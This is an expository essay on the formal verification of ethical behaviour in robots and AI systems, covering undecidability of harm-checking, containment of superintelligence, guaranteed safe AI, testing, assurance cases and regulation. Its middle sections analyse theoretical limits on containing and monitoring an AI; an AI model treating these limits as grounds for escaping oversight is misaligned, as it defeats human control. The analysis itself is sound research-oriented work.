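Asking what a good person would do may not settle what a machine should do. Bonnemains and colleagues cite an experiment by Malle and others in which people judged the same decision in a trolley dilemma differently depending on whether a human, a humanoid robot or a machine-like robot made it. Dennis and Fisher wrote in 2018 that, without an agreed moral framework, the most we can hope for is that systems like theirs produce the right outcome most of the time.

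Some useful properties don't require an agreed answer. A designer could require the drone to consult its operator whenever the theories disagree and there is time:

□( B(theories_disagree) ∧ B(time_to_ask) ⇒ ◊ask_operator )

Neither decision in the table is acceptable under all three theories, so this drone would ask its operator. Bonnemains and colleagues suggest that a machine could also give the operator arguments for and against each option. Someone still has to decide which theories to include and what the drone should do when there is no time to ask.

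### Why no program can check every program

Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that no software can tell, for every AI system, whether it will ever act unethically.

A program computes a function from inputs to outputs. The function has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that if a property holds for some of these functions but not others, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the property holds for its function.

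*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) gives a direct argument about harm. Suppose a program called Harm could take any program and input and always determine correctly whether running that program on that input would harm people.

1. Take any program T and input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
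3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. So anyone could use Harm to find out whether T stops on I.

Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no program can determine, for every program T and input I, whether T stops when given I. Englert and colleagues give the standard proof. If a program A could do this, we could write a second program, A′, that takes the code of any program B and uses A to determine whether B stops when given its own code. A′ runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When A′ is given its own code, it stops exactly when A predicts that it won't, so A is wrong about A′.

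The same argument works if the harmful act in step 2 is a lie, a theft or any other act that the rules forbid, so no universal checker can exist for any of these rules.

Englert and colleagues turn this into a moral problem for a robot. The villain from their earlier example says she has reformed, and delivers new software for the trolley switch with its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a trolley towards the workers, and release her otherwise. Nothing is hidden or random, and each case has one right answer, but no program for the robot can give that answer for every piece of software she might deliver.

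It would not help if she promised that her software always finishes within c·n + c steps, where n is the length of its input and c is a fixed number. She could take any program B and input y, and write switch software that simulates B on y for n steps and sends the trolley towards the workers only if B stops within those steps. Each run is short, but the software is dangerous exactly when B would eventually stop on y, because a long enough input gives the simulation time to reach that point. To tell whether the software is dangerous, the robot would again have to solve the halting problem.

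Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that people apply Rice's theorem too widely. The theorem covers only what a program computes, and two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds. It therefore doesn't cover properties that depend on speed, which Fox thinks include intelligence. Rules with deadlines also depend on speed. An algorithm can decide whether a program makes an emergency call within its first million steps, because the program can read only a limited amount of input in that time and the algorithm can try every possible input. But the objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm argument, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

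### Systems built to be checked

These results concern a checker that must work for every program, so they don't show that any particular robot is impossible to verify. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students to compare companies' claims with Rice's theorem, and states that the guarantees of verification tools "can never be total". That statement is a good reason to reject the company's advertisement, but it would be wrong to apply it to an individual program, such as the toy program that always ends at x = 2, whose proof covers every run.

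The trolley switch is also easy to check if its designer keeps it simple. The argument about fast software applies only when inputs can be any length, but a real switch might have just 20 on/off signals. If the software reads them once and sets the switch, there are 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, and a laptop could try them all.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, generalize this idea. They accept that no algorithm can check every AI system, but argue that engineers can build systems from parts they have already proved correct, combining them with operations that preserve correctness. They also want a guarantee that every system will stop. An ordinary neural network always stops because it performs a fixed number of calculations. An agent that calls the network in a loop may not, so they would add a counter that forces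 it to stop.

For a system that always finishes its computation, Melo and colleagues describe a simple enforcer, in which a "judge" program replaces any unacceptable output with one it accepts. Like other enforcers, it needs at least one acceptable option. An aircraft with only bad landing sites has none unless the judge accepts the least bad site. They recognize that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

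Alfonseca and colleagues are less hopeful about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any person. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that these restrictions would prevent a superintelligence from helping with problems like epidemics and climate change. They therefore conclude that nobody can guarantee its containment.

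That conclusion depends on a demanding definition of containment, in which the control program must block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. Given a formal definition of harm, it is possible to build a more cautious program that allows only actions it can prove harmless within a time limit. That program would also block many harmless actions, perhaps including most of the useful ones, and the theorem does not establish how many.

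Englert and colleagues recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. This would solve their own puzzle, because the robot could check the engineer's proof by routine calculation instead of having to work out for itself whether the switch software is safe. An honest engineer whose software was too complicated to prove safe would have to write a simpler version.

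They also worry that governments could use undecidability to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons as provably unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem doesn't show that any particular weapon had to make any particular mistake.

Systems that rewrite themselves are harder to verify. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that one fixed, finite system can be verified, but argues that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues' approach fails for a system that keeps changing, because a check of one version doesn't cover later ones.

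As with programs, this rules out a method that works for every possible modification. A system could still install only modifications that come with a valid proof of safety, but it would then have to reject some good ones because nobody could prove them safe. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably treats this as a real sacrifice of generality, though it may matter little for a care robot.

### The cost of checking every case

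A check that always finishes may still take too long. The consequence engine's four actions, with four yes-or-no outcomes each, gave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cases. Ten actions with ten outcomes each would give 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 40 trillion years. Melo and colleagues suggest 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable limit, but the same computer would need about 38 million years to check that many cases.

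Several techniques reduce the number of cases:

- *Symmetry reduction* treats cases as the same if they differ only in the order of the actions. This reduces the 65,536 cases to 3,876.
- *Abstraction* ignores details that can't affect the property, as when Bremner and colleagues replaced their robot's distances with comparisons between tasks.
- *Symbolic model checking* uses formulas to represent large sets of states, so that the tool doesn't have to visit each state separately.
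- *Compositional verification* proves facts about the parts of a system and combines them.

For ten actions with ten outcomes, symmetry alone still leaves more than 10²³ cases. Compositional verification is much more effective. Suppose the program goes through the actions one at a time and always keeps the better of the current action and the best so far. A team can check the comparison for every pair of actions, which takes 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. It must also check that if a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as c, then a is at least as good as c. That takes 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. A short proof then shows that the program finds a best action from a list of any length. This approach works only because the program compares actions in such a simple way.

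The robot also needs time to work out what is right. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2024), Jakob Stenseke analysed decision problems based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and found that most become intractable in some way, for example because of the number of combinations, uncertainty or the actions of other agents. Lindner and colleagues' results on whole plans fit this pattern.

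A small change in a robot's moral aim can make its choice much harder to calculate. Suppose a rescue robot has a limited battery, and each rescue uses a known amount of charge. The robot can save as many people as possible by always choosing the remaining rescue that uses the least charge. The problem becomes hard if people also have different chances of survival and the aim is to save the most lives on average. With 60 casualties, there are 2⁶⁰ possible groups to rescue, and no known algorithm is fast in every case.

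Complexity results of this kind usually describe the worst case, and a robot may not need the best possible answer. Suppose the robot ranks people by their chance of survival per unit of charge and rescues them in that order until it lacks the charge to rescue the next person. It then compares this group with the best single rescue and chooses the better option. If the battery has enough charge for each rescue on its own, this method achieves at least half of the best possible total. A team could verify this guarantee, but would have to explain to the public why half is good enough.

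### Can harm be specified?

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose to prove what happens in the world, as well as what an agent decides. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model W, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a safety specification S, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check

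If A describes the AI system, the simplest version of the proof establishes

⊢ (W ∧ A) ⇒ S

When the world model uses probabilities, the proof can instead give an upper limit on the chance of violating S.

Andrew Dickson criticised such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve processes too complex to model accurately enough. He also points out that a guarantee about a physical device is harder to pass on than a mathematical proof. Anyone can check a proof, but they would also have to inspect the device to see whether it matches its description.

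A world model doesn't always need to be accurate, as long as it is cautious. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. It travels 0.35 metres before it stops. If people move at no more than 2 metres per second, a person covers at most 1.2 metres in that time. A robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 1.55 metres will have stopped before they touch. The proof doesn't depend on predicting where anyone is going. But it is much harder to find a similar limit on what a new virus or a persuasive message might do.

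The specification in this example, "The robot never touches a person while it is moving," is also unusually easy to write. A robot that stood still while someone bled to death would satisfy it. A general specification would have to define harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes that, roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default.

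The difficulty is choosing the default. Suppose a resident has fallen. The numbers below measure how well she is afterwards, and the last three columns use different defaults.

| Robot's action | Outcome | Default 2: no help | Default 8: ordinary care | Default 10: best possible care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore her | 2 | no harm | harm | harm |
| Call a nurse | 8 | no harm | no harm | harm |
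| Give expert first aid | 10 | no harm | no harm | no harm |

Whether a robot harms an injured person depends on the level of care taken as the default. Under the lowest default, the robot can ignore her without harming her, while under the highest, even calling a nurse counts as harm if the robot could have given expert first aid. Ordinary care seems the most sensible default, but someone has to decide what a care robot owes a resident, and people can disagree about that even when harm is precisely defined.

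More recent work such as *Formal Raising* accepts narrower guarantees, recommending checks on a model's actions and tool calls instead of its internal workings. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that methods such as shields and proofs attached to code must each give up some generality, speed or exactness. Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can accept much of this, because their guarantees already depend on a world model and a specification. It is harder to say whether a system would still be useful under a specification strict enough to prevent serious harm. Nobody appears to have published a proof that a general-purpose AI system meets such a specification in an open environment, so there is little evidence either way. The approach is already practical for a robot that only has to avoid bumping into people.

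## Judging whether a system has been adequately verified

A buyer can't tell from the phrase "formally verified" whether a proof covers one small program or everything a robot does in a room. Even a proof about a small program is unusual. Dyoub and Lisi report that most work on machine ethics is evaluated only informally or not at all.

A regulator, an insurer or the manager of a care home may have to judge whether a system has been adequately verified. Charisi and colleagues point out that people use evidence from verification for different purposes. Engineers want to find the remaining faults, users want a machine that respects the norms they live by, and insurers want to know who is liable. They suggest that if a supplier states clearly how far the verification went, a regulator or user can decide whether it went far enough.

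### Six questions for an assessor

1. Which property did the team prove? The assessor should see the formula, a reading of it in plain language, and an example of behaviour that would violate it. If nobody can give an example, the property may be one that no system could fail, like the duty to approve or not approve every loan application.
2. Which component does the proof cover? For the humanoid NAO, it covered the module that chose between tasks, but not the simulator or the planner.
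3. Which model did the tool check? It may have been the program itself, a simplified copy or an older version. The assessor should also ask which perceptions the model includes and how many options it compares.
4. What does the proof assume about sensing and people? Examples are accurate sensors, clear speech and a limit on how fast people walk.
5. Whose rules are they? The assessor should ask who wrote and approved them, whether the people affected took part, and whether anyone checked the rules for conflicts.
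6. What is the evidence for each assumption? Every answer to question 4 needs a measurement, a test or a good argument behind it.

Question 6 usually takes the most work, and most of the evidence has to come from methods other than proof.

### What testing adds to a proof

A simulator can run the robot's real control code with realistic physics, but unlike a model checker, it covers only a sample of situations. Trials use the real robot and real people, and are so slow and expensive that a team may run only a hundred.

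Coverage-driven testing makes better use of a simulator. One program generates varied test situations, and another feeds them to the simulated robot. A checker looks for violations of each requirement, and a coverage collector counts how often each requirement applied. The count matters because a robot can't violate a requirement that never applies. For example, if nobody refuses help in 10,000 simulated falls, the results provide no evidence that the robot respects refusals.

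All these methods take the rules as given. To test the rules, a team can ask ethicists to judge particular scenarios. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed an "ethical Turing test" in 2000, and Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson later developed and used one. As Charisi and colleagues describe it, the system and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the system passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's.

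Comparing a system's choices with an ethicist's can expose a bad rule that a proof would miss, but a pass is hard to interpret. A robot that agrees with an ethicist on 19 dilemmas out of 20 may disagree on the one where somebody could die. When ethicists disagree, the result depends on which of them the team asked. Charisi and colleagues add that every objection to Alan Turing's original test, which judges a machine by how well it imitates a person, also applies here. One objection is that similar answers can come from very different reasoning.

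If the system has explicit rules, the team can also turn the answers the ethicists agreed on into properties for a model checker to check, as Dennis and Fisher did for the aircraft's landing sites.

### Three methods that disagreed about one robot

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) used model checking, simulation and physical trials on BERT 2, a humanoid robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot holds out the leg and uses its sensors to check whether the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. It should let go only if all three are true. The requirements concerned safety and performance, but the same kinds of error could undermine an ethical claim.

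One requirement was that at least 95% of handovers succeed, which the researchers considered suitable for a factory. The methods first gave three different success rates:

| | Model checking | Simulation | Trials with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First result | almost 100% | 80% | 88% |
| After corrections | 88.0% | 87.8% | not repeated |

An assessor who saw only the first model-checking result would have concluded that the robot met the factory requirement. The proof was correct for its model, but the model assumed that each sensor was right 95% of the time and that the robot could keep taking readings until all three sensors agreed, which they nearly always did eventually. The model also left out the possibility that the robot would drop the leg.

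The simulation had the opposite problem. Its robot dropped the leg far too often, partly because the researchers left some physical parameters at their default values. When they tested the real robot's grip separately, it failed in only 3 of 100 attempts.

In the trials, ten volunteers each made ten attempts. The pressure sensor failed to register the person's pull in 7 of the 98 handovers that got that far, and the location sensor missed the person's hand in 3. The grip failed in 2 of the 100 attempts. The researchers changed the formal model so that each sensor took one reading per handover, and added the grip failures and a rare software crash. The new result is roughly the product of the chances that each part works:

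0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 0.88

The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had used the trial results to correct both the simulation and the formal model. It shows that they had found a consistent explanation of the failures, but they would have needed new trials to test whether the corrected models could predict anything. The 100 trials alone do suggest that the robot misses the 95% target, since they are compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%.

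The software crash happened once in 500 simulation runs and never in the trials. At that rate, there is about an 82% chance that it would not occur in 100 trials.

Another requirement was that the robot must not let go if the person isn't ready. Model checking gave this a probability of 100%, but the model assumed that the person was always ready and that the sensors never wrongly reported readiness. Webster and colleagues made the second assumption because the trials had produced no such error. The trials could not have produced one, because the volunteers had practised the task and were ready every time. The simulation tested the requirement 53 times and found no violation, but its checker defined "ready" as "the sensors report that the person is ready". None of the three methods tested what happens when the sensors wrongly report that a person is ready.

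Eight of the ten volunteers were roboticists, robotics students or robotics entrepreneurs, and all ten were told to try to succeed. The results are therefore weak evidence about tired factory workers, and even weaker evidence about frail patients.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a case similar to BERT 2. A robot for grasping space debris seemed to meet its requirements in simulation, but tests on physical hardware revealed gaps. The report concludes that assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved".

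### Assurance cases

Once a team has proofs, simulations, trials and reviews, someone has to argue that together they justify using the robot. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Safety engineers have used such cases for decades, and Britain's offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988.

Many teams draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim goes at the top, and the team splits it into smaller claims until each one is supported by evidence. The diagram also records the context, the assumptions and the reasons the smaller claims support the larger one. An assessor can therefore see which claims each proof supports and which claims lack support.

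Software can produce some of the evidence. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses templates to turn structured requirements into logical properties. Model checkers and theorem provers then check these properties, and the results go into the assurance case automatically. This should make it easier to keep the evidence up to date when the design changes, but it doesn't show that the requirements were the right ones.

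Researchers at the University of York have extended the method to ethics. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) provide a template called PRAISE in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The template's main claim is that using a particular system for a particular purpose in a particular setting is ethically acceptable. They define "ethically acceptable" to mean that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system.

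They illustrate the template with an imagined service of driverless taxis from a city's railway station. The team makes four arguments:

- The service benefits identified groups, such as passengers, local residents and the operator.
- The team has managed the risks of unjustified harm, including psychological harm, discrimination and damage to the environment as well as injury.
- The service does not unduly restrict people's control over their own lives.
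- The benefits, remaining risks and restrictions are fairly distributed among everyone affected.

A principle of transparency supports all four arguments. The argument about fairness is directly below the main claim and draws on the other three. For example, if passengers got all the convenience and pedestrians all the added danger, the pedestrians could reasonably object even if the total benefit was large. A proof that the taxi follows its driving rules would support only part of the argument about harm.

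Two objections to any such template are that ethical principles are too vague to settle conflicts and that engineers ignore them in practice. Porter and colleagues reply that they define their terms, that the template includes a place to argue about trade-offs, and that regulation will make ethics harder to ignore. They intend the template to support human judgement, not replace it. The taxi service is hypothetical, so it is unknown whether the template does this reliably. A useful test would be to give two teams the same real system and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

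*Ethics Assurance in Swarm Engineering* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a different main claim, that identifying and reducing moral risks helps a mission succeed. It defines ethics assurance as creating grounds for justified confidence in that claim. Its example is a swarm of drones that keeps birds away from airport runways, where the birds' interests count as well as people's. The proposed method uses simulation and optimisation to explore situations in which moral considerations conflict, and the assurance process examines both the optimisation and the human moral judgements. The preprint lists unsolved problems, including how to score options and resolve the conflicts.

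Linking ethics to the mission is a poor substitute for the question in PRAISE, although it may persuade a company's board to pay for the work, because the drones could clear the runway on schedule and still injure birds unnecessarily. An assessor should therefore read the top claim of an "ethics assurance case" before the evidence.

### What standards and the law require

Certification is a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) explains that a certificate means a system is legally safe enough and the risk of using it is acceptable. The usual process assumes that engineers can list all the hazards in advance and that the list will not change, which may be false for an autonomous system. The paper proposes that the system itself monitor whether it is still operating within the limits of its certificate.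 For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the system would recognise a fault and could alert its operator.

In 2018, Fisher and colleagues found that standards generally ignored autonomy. One exception was the British standard BS 8611. It lists ethical issues for robot designers to consider but, as Charisi and colleagues note, does not prescribe the ethical requirements. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since published two relevant standards, both dated 2021. IEEE 7000 is useful for examining whose rules a robot follows, because it describes a process for finding out what stakeholders value and turning those values into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. IEEE 7001 defines testable levels of transparency for different groups, such as users, certifiers and accident investigators, which helps in assessing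 whether outsiders can inspect the rules. Neither standard makes formal proof a general requirement.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds chosen beforehand. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Whether a care robot counts as high-risk depends on what it does and which product laws apply to it.

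A manufacturer could include a proof in its technical documentation, but the Act neither requires one nor treats one as sufficient. No regulator appears to require formal proof of ethical behaviour, and there seems to be no public record of one approving a system based on such a proof. The closest thing to a precedent is in aviation, where DO-333, a supplement to the main software standard, lets developers use formal methods as part of the evidence that airborne software meets its requirements, though those requirements are technical rather than ethical.

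Regulators may have good reason to want more proofs. Fisher and colleagues give a typical aviation limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

### A care robot's claim, question by question

Suppose a supplier offers a care home an invented robot called Robin with this claim: "Robin's ethical behaviour has been formally verified. It always calls a nurse when a resident has fallen, unless the resident refuses help." The supplier's file contains a proof, produced with the model checker AJPF, of this property:

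□( B(fallen) ∧ ¬B(refuses) ⇒ ◊call_nurse )

The file also contains these test results:

- Robin detected 38 of 40 falls staged by healthy volunteers.
- In conversations with 100 volunteers who wanted help, it mistook the answer for a refusal 4 times.
- The care home's wireless network delivered 990 of 1,000 test calls.
- Three ethicists agreed with Robin's choice in 18 of 20 scenarios. Both disagreements concerned residents with dementia who refused help.

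| Question | What the evidence supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which property? | Robin eventually calls if it believes that someone has fallen and does not believe that they have refused help | how soon it calls, and whether it respects a refusal |
| Which component? | the program that makes the decision | the fall detector, speech recognition and network |
| Which model? | the program as supplied, with perceptions arriving in any order | behaviours that staff add later |
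| Which assumptions? | Robin usually detects a fall and understands the answer | frail residents, darkness, unclear speech |
| Whose rules? | the ethicists mostly agree with them | what residents want, and what to do about dementia |
| What evidence for the assumptions? | tests with volunteers and on the home's network | tests with people like the residents |

The formula sets no deadline, so a call three hours later would satisfy it. It also allows Robin to call after a refusal, as "unless" does in a SLEEC rule. The supplier could fix both problems by adding a time limit and a second property about refusals, then rerunning the model checker.

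The proof would also stop applying the first time a nurse changed Robin's routine, unless behaviours added by staff were verified too. Farrell and colleagues describe a real home assistant, Care-O-bot, whose users can create new behaviours from existing ones. Its researchers model-checked the robot's decisions and also provided support for verifying the behaviours that users add. Robin would need similar support.

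The word "always" fails on the supplier's own figures. If the errors are independent, the chance that a resident who has fallen and wants help gets a call through to a nurse is about

0.95 × 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.90

In a home with 50 such falls a year, Robin would fail to get a nurse about five times. This estimate is uncertain, because 38 successes out of 40 are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%. The volunteers may also have been easier to detect and understand than the residents.

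The evidence might still justify using Robin alongside the home's alarms and night rounds, once the supplier has added the deadline and the home has decided, with residents, families and clinicians, how Robin should respond to people with dementia. It would not justify cancelling the night rounds, because a resident left lying on the floor until morning as a result could reasonably object, even though the decision program had behaved as proved.
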